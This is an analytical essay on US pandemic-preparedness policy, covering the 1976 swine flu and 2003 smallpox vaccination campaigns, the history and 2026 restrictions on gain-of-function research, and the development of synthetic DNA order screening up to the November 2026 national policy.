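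One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, and asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. Alexander had not been invited. Ford asked whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke, though one participant later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

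### Forty-five million injections

The case for vaccinating everyone weakened over the spring, as nobody found another outbreak. In a survey that began in April, 15 experts put the chance of further swine influenza outbreaks at 10%, and thought an epidemic would be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. Britain limited itself to a small stockpile and a programme for people at high risk. By June, Sabin no longer supported immediate vaccination and wanted to store the vaccine until the virus reappeared, with trained volunteers ready to give it. The CDC's advisers heard the argument for waiting but voted to go ahead.

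That summer insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress responded in August by making the federal government, instead of the companies, liable for injuries, as Chief Judge Stapleton explains in *Gaul v. United States* (1984). Sencer and Millar believe that the dispute convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

Injections began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths. The CDC pointed out that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection, but it had not explained this to the public beforehand.

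In late November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had recently had the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. By then about 45 million people had been vaccinated in ten weeks, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. The vaccine caused roughly ten extra cases per million recipients, according to *Lighting Strikes Twice*, or about 450 in all. The comparable figure for the 2009 pandemic vaccine was one to three per million.

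GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* reports that by December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for almost $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, worth $36,600. The government later agreed that claimants with Guillain-Barré syndrome had to prove only that the vaccine had caused it, not that anyone had been negligent. It eventually paid roughly $90 million.

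The side effect was a serious harm, but Sencer and Millar are right that it would have looked small beside a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from the side effect at about one in two million. The 1957 pandemic killed at least 70,000 Americans, or about one in 2,500. Even a 1% chance of another like it would have meant an average risk of death of one in 250,000, eight times the risk from the vaccine. While the virus was not spreading, though, people were running the vaccine's risk for a benefit that most of them could have had later, if the virus came back.

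### Smallpox vaccine for health workers

The anthrax letters of 2001 made a smallpox attack seem plausible. As the United States prepared to invade Iraq, officials also feared that Iraq had kept stocks of the virus. On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a national vaccination programme. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) calls this an "extraordinary policy decision", because it meant vaccinating people against a disease that no longer existed, with a vaccine that had well-known risks.

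About 500,000 military personnel had to take the vaccine, but it was voluntary for civilians. The government hoped to begin by vaccinating about 500,000 civilian health workers, who would treat the first patients and vaccinate everyone else after an attack. Up to 10 million more health and emergency workers were to follow. By the end of 2003, fewer than 40,000 civilians had taken part, about 8% of the first target.

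Doctors reported 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or the sac around it, about one for every 1,800 people vaccinated. The vaccine very probably caused these cases, which planners had not expected. Another ten people had heart attacks or related problems, and two of them died, but nobody has shown that the vaccine was responsible. The CDC began turning away volunteers with known heart disease.

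Recruitment was already far behind when the heart cases came to light in March. The Institute of Medicine found from surveys and interviews that health workers had weighed a known and considerable risk against a benefit nobody could describe to them. Its main finding, according to Relias Media's *IOM*, was that the CDC never made a case for the vaccine. Congress did not create a compensation scheme for injured volunteers until April, when most of the eventual volunteers had already taken part. Some hospitals also worried that staff might pass the live virus in the vaccine to vulnerable patients.

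A nurse deciding whether to volunteer for the smallpox vaccine could not have calculated whether the benefit outweighed the risk, because the intelligence about Iraq was secret. Past experience suggested that the vaccine would kill about one in a million first-time recipients, and smallpox killed about 30% of those it infected. Counting deaths alone, the vaccine was worth taking if it removed at least a one in 300,000 chance of catching smallpox. A nurse who believed an attack was likely might easily have put the chance higher than that, but no smallpox turned up after the invasion.

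The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* went further and urged the government to offer the vaccine to the public, arguing that even a localised attack could kill a million or more Americans. In August 2003 an Institute of Medicine panel advised against doing so. Its chairman, Brian Strom, said that offering the vaccine indiscriminately "did not meet the standards of medical ethics", according to HealthDay's *Panel* (2003).

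### When a false alarm is still a good bet

Insuring a house that never burns down is not a mistake. The fair way to judge a decision is an expected-cost test, which compares what each option would have cost on average across everything that might have happened, using only what people could have known at the time.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) analysed vaccination against swine influenza in a paper published the day before injections began. They used a 10% chance of an epidemic and estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. The example below uses those two figures, and its other figures are invented. Making vaccine for everyone costs $100 million, and injecting it costs another $100 million. Vaccinating everyone in advance prevents half the harm from an epidemic. Storing the vaccine and injecting it only after a second outbreak prevents 40%, because some people fall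 ill before the vaccine reaches them.

| Policy | Cost without an epidemic | Cost with an epidemic | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $6 billion | $600 million |
| Make the vaccine and inject it at once | $200 million | $3.2 billion | $500 million |
| Make it, store it, inject after a second outbreak | $100 million | $3.8 billion | $470 million |

Vaccinating everyone immediately is better than doing nothing, even though the alarm is false nine times in ten. The absence of an epidemic in 1976 therefore doesn't prove that the decision to vaccinate was bad. The stronger criticism is that officials had a better option and hardly considered it.

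With these costs, doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of an epidemic is below about 4%, storing the vaccine is cheapest between about 4% and 14%, and vaccinating at once is cheapest above that. The advisers' private guesses ranged from 2% to 20%, so they may have agreed on a programme while holding beliefs that supported three different policies. Stating their estimates openly would have revealed this disagreement.

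The ranking also depends on severity, which is why the comparison with 1918 mattered so much. If an epidemic would cost $60 billion instead of $6 billion, a few weeks' delay does ten times as much damage, and injecting at once becomes the cheapest policy at any probability above about 1.6%. Sencer's choice would have been reasonable if a virus as bad as the 1918 one had been that likely to spread, but few of the advisers seem to have thought it was.

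The analysis by Schoenbaum and colleagues was also unfavourable to the programme. It found that offering the vaccine to the whole population would not bring the largest net benefit, and that a programme limited to adults aged 25 and over would be economically justified if more than 59% accepted. In a Gallup poll in August 1976, 53% of Americans said they intended to have the injection, but fewer than a third of adults did.

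The case for waiting was stronger with smallpox, at least for the general public. The vaccine can still protect people who receive it within a few days of exposure, smallpox usually spreads more slowly than influenza, and the government had already stockpiled enough vaccine for the whole population. Vaccinating some health workers in advance was easier to defend, because someone had to be able to treat the first patients safely. It's much less clear that this required vaccinating 500,000 people, let alone 10 million.

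### Storing vaccine and setting a trigger

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend splitting such decisions into stages. The government would order the vaccine at the first sign of danger and announce at the same time what evidence would lead it to begin vaccinating, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that officials in 1976 had failed to separate the decision to produce it from the decision to immunise the whole country.

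A trigger set in advance also protects the policy from politics. Sencer had reason to fear that if the White House had to decide again during an election campaign, it might do so for the wrong reasons. With a public trigger, officials don't have to reopen the argument when an outbreak occurs or defend injections when there is none. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to write down all their other assumptions, such as one dose being enough for children. Field trials that began in April showed this was wrong, and a written list would have made the result a reason to review the plan.

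The best objection to storing the vaccine and waiting for a trigger is that the trigger might come too late. CDC officials estimated in 1976 that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, and that a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist who advised the government that year, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But leading sceptics in the states said they could plan and vaccinate within two months if the virus reappeared, and Alexander noted that there had been a longer warning in 1918 before the first severe wave. Nobody could be sure a new pandemic would allow as much time. In the example, where early vaccination prevents 50% of the harm, storing the vaccine is still cheaper as long as late vaccination prevents at least 35%.

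Scientists in 1976 could not tell from a laboratory sample how deadly an influenza virus would be. Any trigger that required evidence of severity therefore meant waiting until people somewhere had died, as Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledged.

The United States came close to a staged approach during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when it ordered vaccine in the spring and settled the details of its use over the summer. Most doses still arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, though this was mainly because the virus grew slowly in eggs. Separating the decision to order vaccine from the decision to use it doesn't help if the vaccine isn't ready when the trigger for using it is met.

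### What false alarms do to trust

Neustadt and Fineberg expected the 1976 episode to damage new ventures in preventive medicine more than it damaged the CDC itself, because people would accuse the agency of crying "wolf" when it proposed such ventures. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". But they thought the effect on the general public was probably small, and admitted that nobody had good information about it.

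The evidence has remained thin. The number of people vaccinated each week in 1976 rose after the Pittsburgh deaths, from 2.4 million that week to 6.4 million in the second week of November, before falling to 2.3 million a month later. Fear may have contributed to the fall, but so did the shortage of vaccine for children and the absence of any swine influenza. Health workers had plenty of other reasons to refuse vaccination in 2003, so the poor turnout that year should not be blamed on 1976.

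Officials felt the consequences more directly. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977, and Neustadt and Fineberg found participants still visibly upset more than a year later. Anyone at the CDC could see that they might lose their job for acting on an uncertain threat. They had also known from the beginning that they would get the blame if they did too little. Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong, and in 2006 he and Millar wrote that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact.

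Governments still acted after the false alarm. Less than two weeks after taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release the suspended vaccine. Another influenza strain had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was combined with the swine influenza vaccine. He released the combined vaccine for people at high risk. When an H1N1 virus returned in 1977, the government proposed a programme mainly for the elderly and the chronically ill. This response was much narrower than Ford's, though the disease was also mild and liability was still unsettled.

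Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC could have kept more of its reputation by being candid about the odds. Almost everyone who advised Sencer thought a pandemic was less likely than not. If he and Ford had told the public so in March and presented the vaccine as insurance, the quiet autumn would have matched their forecast.

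## Restricting experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is uncontroversial, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The contentious experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn which changes to look for in nature or whether a vaccine would still work. Restricting them is pre-emptive, since nobody has shown that such an experiment ever started an epidemic. But the United States, which funds much of the world's research on pathogens, has mostly changed its rules after accidents and public disputes. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told the Senate that officials spent years on each policy but developed it in reaction to the threat they perceived at the time.

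### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. The teams wanted to find out whether the virus could become contagious among mammals. NIH helped pay for both studies.

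In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the methods so that nobody could copy the work. Opponents replied that scientists tracking H5N1 in poultry needed to know which changes to watch for, and that there was no workable way to share the details only with trusted people. In February 2012 a WHO meeting favoured full publication. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

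The argument over publication concerned deliberate misuse and did not reduce the risk of an accident, because labs already had the viruses in their freezers. NIH could have considered both dangers years earlier, when it decided whether to fund the experiments.

H5N1 researchers around the world voluntarily paused this work in January 2012 to allow time for discussion. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed a year later, and that the US government published new rules in February 2013. The rules required an extra review before the government would fund experiments like Fouchier's. A broader policy on dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins.

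### The 2014 pause and the 2017 review

Three lapses at US government laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. Staff at the CDC had handled live anthrax they believed was dead, possibly exposing dozens of people. Another CDC laboratory had sent out samples of a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. A worker clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

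That October the White House stopped funding selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). None of the summer's mistakes had happened in a gain-of-function experiment, but they still gave some reason for the pause. If well-funded government laboratories can lose track of smallpox, it's sensible to ask whether anyone should be adding new and more contagious viruses to their stocks.

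The government used the pause to commission the thousand-page risk assessment that Thorstad cites. In January 2017 the White House published guidance for a new review, and NIH lifted the pause that December. Under the new framework, the health department reviewed proposals before funding any work likely to create or enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent in people.

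The review depended on NIH to refer projects, and the department kept the reviewers' names secret. By early 2023, the reviewers had examined only a handful of projects. Scientists might have been proposing few dangerous experiments, or NIH might have been reading the definition too narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which, because they could not see the projects NIH had decided not to refer.

### COVID-19 and the question of its origin

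The COVID-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a national political issue. The pandemic began in Wuhan, home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for the study of bat coronaviruses. NIH had funded some of the institute's work through an American organisation. The institute's researchers had altered bat viruses, and NIH had not sent that work for review under the 2017 framework. The altered viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

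The origin of the pandemic is unresolved. Many of the earliest known patients had links to, or lived near, a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. Samples from its stalls contained genetic traces of both the virus and animals that can catch it, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. China has withheld records that might clear the Wuhan laboratories, but nobody has shown that any of these laboratories had the virus before the outbreak. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided.

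If the virus came from an accident, it could still have been natural, because a researcher might have caught it while collecting samples from bats or growing it in a laboratory. A ban on making pathogens more dangerous would prevent only accidents with enhanced viruses. Better laboratory safety would help with both natural and enhanced viruses. Neither measure would have stopped an infection at a market.

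A plausible suspicion that research had caused a pandemic was reason enough for officials to review the rules before the question was settled. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the May 2024 policy to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) describe years of deliberation by an expert panel alongside a heated public debate about whether the virus had come from a market or a laboratory. The new policy required special review for more experiments than before, but for fewer than a 2023 draft that many scientists had opposed. Institutions had a year to prepare.

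The policy never properly took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), Trump implied that such work might have caused the pandemic. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of the research, called the order a "major step", while other critics were disappointed that it did not immediately impose a permanent ban, Reason (2025) reported.

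The new policy was due in September 2025 but came almost eleven months late. Until then, the order left scientists unsure which controls applied, although it was intended to tighten control. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether research that the 2024 policy would have covered still fell under the older rules.

### The July 2026 ban

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published on 28 July, ends federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. The first is that the work aims at one of seven outcomes, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

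- making an agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror life
- weakening people's immunity to it or the protection a vaccine gives
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- helping it to survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the influenza virus of 1918

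The second condition is that the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly. Another is a disease that causes serious losses in farm trade.

Earlier rules applied to listed agents or to pathogens with pandemic potential. The new definition can cover any microbe or toxin that harms people, animals or plants. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Unlike the select agent list, the definition covers new viruses from the start, but scientists and officials will sometimes disagree about individual experiments.

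Scientists must first decide whether a proposal meets the definition, and confirm their answer in writing. If it might, their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and the proposal goes to a single board that serves all federal agencies. The board includes specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. The board has 90 days to recommend whether the work can go ahead, or 30 in an emergency. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared safe. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, as arguing that agencies will no longer assess their own projects.

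A scientist whose work unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the result is not recognised and reported, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal grants and be barred from new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. Funding contracts must also make compliance a condition that matters to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly gave a false assurance of compliance could then be sued for three times the government's loss.

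These penalties are heavy for a rule whose limits are unclear. For instance, a footnote requires officials to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the main text rules out banned research "in any circumstance". It isn't clear whether a large enough benefit could exempt an experiment that otherwise meets the definition.

### Projects on hold

By July 2025, NIH had suspended 40 projects under Trump's order. About half involve tuberculosis, which still kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so specialists don't usually regard it as a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous epidemic. Some others study the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and don't use pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

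The new policy might release many of the suspended projects. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that an experiment with treatable tuberculosis would not have severe enough consequences to fall under the ban. But NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the suspensions in place until the board exists and agencies have issued their own detailed rules, so projects that the government may eventually decide are harmless remain suspended until then.

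It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadline for issuing guidance. One passage of the policy gave them 120 days, which ended on 17 November counting from the date on the document, or on 25 November counting from publication. Another passage allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The board was due in October. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused in early September, and neither agency guidance nor a list of board members was easy to find in early December. The agencies may still have issued guidance on time, because they can send instructions to universities without much publicity.

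### How often laboratories have accidents

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, and the escapes with the clearest histories show how differently such accidents can end.

| Escape | First infections | Further spread |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | Unknown; probably a laboratory or a vaccine trial | Worldwide, with perhaps 700,000 deaths |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, England, 1978 | A photographer who worked above a laboratory, and who died | One relative, who survived |
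| SARS, Singapore and Taiwan, 2003 | One researcher in each place | None |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Two researchers | Seven people, one of whom died |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | More than 10,000 people near a vaccine factory | None known |

The influenza of 1977, the only known pandemic that people probably started, mainly infected those under about 25, because older people had already been exposed to similar viruses. In 2015, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, and Michelle Rozo thought a vaccine trial that went wrong was a likelier cause than a laboratory accident. They objected to using 1977 as an argument against gain-of-function research. The swine flu scare at Fort Dix in 1976, which was a false alarm, may have helped to cause the pandemic by reviving interest in H1N1 vaccines.

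Gronvall and Rozo are right that we can learn little from the 1977 outbreak about whether it is wise to enhance viruses, since nobody had enhanced this one. The same is true of every escape in the table. But the 1977 outbreak shows that a single mistake can spread a virus worldwide, and an enhanced virus that escaped might spread as far.

Accident rates are hard to estimate because nobody has a complete count of accidents or of the hours people spend working with dangerous pathogens. NIH's current reporting rules cover only research with genetically modified or synthetic material at institutions it supports. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would also require institutions to report accidents with unmodified human pathogens, including any incident in the two highest classes of containment laboratory. This reform would be useful even without further bans on experiments.

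The best-known estimate comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Tom Inglesby. In 2014, they used federal records of American high-containment laboratories to count four infected workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), which gives each laboratory roughly a 0.2% chance of a worker infection per year.

Suppose a laboratory works with a contagious, enhanced virus. If it has a 0.2% chance each year of a worker becoming infected, and an infected worker has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, then its annual chance of causing a pandemic is one in 5,000. If the pandemic killed as many people as COVID-19, about 22 million, the expected toll would average about 4,400 deaths per year of operation. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would together have about a 2% chance of starting a pandemic.

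Fouchier rejected estimates of this kind, arguing that his laboratory had far stronger safeguards than average. The infections in the federal records also involved microbes that rarely pass between people, so they are an imperfect guide to influenza. If the chance of infection were a hundred times lower, the average death toll would fall to 44 a year. But some infections probably go unreported, and a virus more lethal than the one behind COVID-19 would raise the toll.

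### Whether the research is worth the risk

In the example, a year's work would have to offer at least a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, or some equivalent benefit, to justify the danger. That bar is higher than it may sound, because most single research projects contribute very little to stopping a pandemic. Many of their results are also available in safer ways, such as studying viruses that have already changed in nature or working with weakened strains.

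Supporters of the ban think the most dangerous experiments fail this test. The Department of Health and Human Services promises in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) that public money will advance medicine "without exposing Americans to biological risks". No research policy can guarantee that, since working with an ordinary pathogen also carries some risk. A better argument for the ban is that a study's benefits are usually modest and can often wait, while a single escape could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

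The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" that the country needs in order to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see the government pay for better facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, says that a complete end to funding would undermine "our primary defense". The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, but much of the research that leads to them begins years before there is a product to develop.

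The ferret experiments are a good test of what this research contributes. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists could check the virus for changes that laboratory work had linked to spread between mammals. That was useful, but the same change can have different effects in different strains, so finding one doesn't establish that the strain is dangerous. It's also hard to name a decision about vaccines or outbreak control that a government would have made differently without the ferret studies.

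Gronvall, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), thinks the people who wrote the policy meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Scientists often run experiments because they can't predict the results, and losing funding for five years could end a career. A cautious university might therefore drop any study that remotely resembled banned work. Nobody would record the loss of those studies as an effect of the policy, because they would never begin.

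Lipsitch has campaigned for stricter control of this research for years, and is not satisfied either. In the same report, he warned that the ways officials might apply the text "range from too permissive to too restrictive". An official who worried about every conceivable harm could stop much ordinary microbiology, since studying how bacteria resist antibiotics may produce resistant bacteria. One who demanded firm evidence of "significant" consequences could approve a dangerous influenza experiment, because nobody can show in advance that a new virus would spread among people. Scientists make the first judgement about their own proposals, and have an obvious interest in the outcome. Agencies are supposed to check those judgements, but will audit at most a quarter of the declarations of safety.

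The risk of a catastrophic accident is a reason to ban the few experiments that could make a lethal virus spread easily between people. It is a much weaker reason to stop research on tuberculosis or antibodies, where an accident would be serious but doctors could contain it. A ban limited to those few experiments would also be easier for scientists to follow, though someone would still have to decide which experiments it covered.

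### What a funding rule leaves out

Research agencies can attach conditions to their grants without a new law, so successive presidents have used funding rules to control these experiments. The conditions bind only researchers and institutions that accept the funding. In 2022 Boston University was criticized for a study that combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. The university replied that the federal review rules did not apply because the government had not funded the work, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

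The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Universities and companies that receive federal money for the life sciences must now report dangerous gain-of-function work each year, even when somebody else pays for it, but they do not have to stop it. Companies that take no federal money do not have to report it, though the government encourages them to adopt similar safeguards and hints that refusing might count against them if they apply for funds later. According to the policy, a ban covering everyone in the United States would require an act of Congress.

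Congress could pass a law covering all such research, since the select agent programme already regulates private laboratories regardless of who funds them. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would create an independent review or ban federal funding, but a funding ban would not restrict privately funded research. In a 2024 newspaper article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts wanted Congress to apply that year's policy to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever funded it.

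The United States influences research abroad mainly through funding. The new policy ends funding for life sciences research in China and other "countries of concern", and requires projects elsewhere to meet American safety standards. A foreign laboratory that depended on American grants would have a strong reason to comply, but one with other funders could continue without them, and the American government would lose its right to inspect the project's records and ask for changes. If the ban moved an experiment from a well-run American laboratory to a worse one overseas, it might increase the risk to Americans. Nobody knows how often that would happen, and some experiments would probably stop altogether.

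An international agreement could cover more laboratories, but the WHO Pandemic Agreement does not restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and neither does the treaty banning biological weapons, which permits research for peaceful purposes. Governments would find it hard to verify compliance with such a restriction, because the same equipment and skills are used in ordinary vaccine research.

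## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Someone who wanted to make a virus for an attack would ignore a ban on dangerous experiments, but unless they could get a live sample, they would probably need synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies began screening orders in the early 2000s, and governments slowly turned the practice into policy, although nobody had used synthetic DNA in a mass-casualty attack.

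### Why DNA orders are a control point

The synthetic poliovirus of 2002 showed that an attacker may not need a sample of a pathogen. The US health department concluded in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) that synthesis had made high-risk agents potentially much more available.

Purchases of synthetic DNA are easier for governments to control than sequences or skills. Many sequences are in public databases, and biologists learn the skills for ordinary work, so governments can do little about either. But a company has to make the DNA and ship it to a particular customer, and it can refuse the order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard this step as the main opportunity to intercept misuse.

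The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* stresses, however, that making a biological weapon still takes many steps and a great deal of expertise. Some specialists have therefore doubted that cheaper DNA adds much to the danger. They may be right about most would-be attackers, who would fail with or without screening. Screening matters more for the few people who have the skills but no access to a pathogen.

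### How screening works

A supplier's software compares each order with databases of known genetic sequences to find "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as a name on a sanctions list.

Most orders raise no concern, and the supplier ships them. If the software flags one, an expert examines the match and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. A university laboratory developing a vaccine can usually give a good reason. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. Suppliers also keep records, typically for eight years, so investigators can trace who bought what.

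Customers may not want to show their designs to a third party, because an unpublished sequence may be worth a lot of money. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences from the database.

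### Companies act first

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of synthetic DNA orders to a few American and German companies. One of the first was Blue Heron Biotech, near Seattle, which agreed after the 2001 anthrax letters to test software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents.

In 2004 Congress gave the companies another reason to organise by making unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law's definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably included the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and suppliers worried that they might unwittingly help someone commit the crime by filling an ordinary order.

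In June 2006, a reporter for the Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA in the name of an invented company and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, at less than 0.05% of the virus's genome, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common security practices. They also wanted to lobby for sensible regulation and have it in place before anything bad happened.

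The consortium depended on volunteers and faded away, and in 2009 its successors disagreed over cost. German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to examine suspicious matches. Two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers dropped the idea within months. That November they joined three other firms in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept the human reviewers. Its members now include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI.

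### From advice to a condition of funding

The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended in December 2006 requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update and needed no new regulator. HHS published it in October 2010 as the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*.

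The guidance asked suppliers to look mainly for sequences from pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated, so, like the select agent list, it was weak against anything new. It left out short single strands of DNA, which HHS considered harder to misuse and much harder to screen. Some suppliers complained that the guidance set a lower standard than they already met. Still, a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found widespread voluntary compliance.

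In January 2018 Canadian scientists published an account of building horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many specialists had thought too large and complex to synthesise. The White House began reviewing the screening guidance that year, but the review stalled until 2020, and HHS did not issue a revised version until October 2023.

The requirement the board had wanted came through President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence, also issued in October 2023. The order led to a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the condition covered purchases of both synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Twist Bioscience (2024), for example, published a one-page statement that it screened orders and customers, reported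 suspicious orders, kept records and protected its data.

The first stage of the framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed an order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they finished 15 months late.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

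To qualify, suppliers must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a verified screening system. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The screening systems will also send reports to the authorities, who will no longer depend entirely on a company's willingness to report its own customers.

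The largest change from 2024 is that the government will check suppliers' claims. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Officials can't count the attacks that screening deters, but they can use these tests to measure how often it catches a dangerous order. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS will publish a list of the suppliers that qualify.

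The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. Manufacturers don't have to retrofit or buy back machines already in use, though the government encourages them to accept trade-ins.

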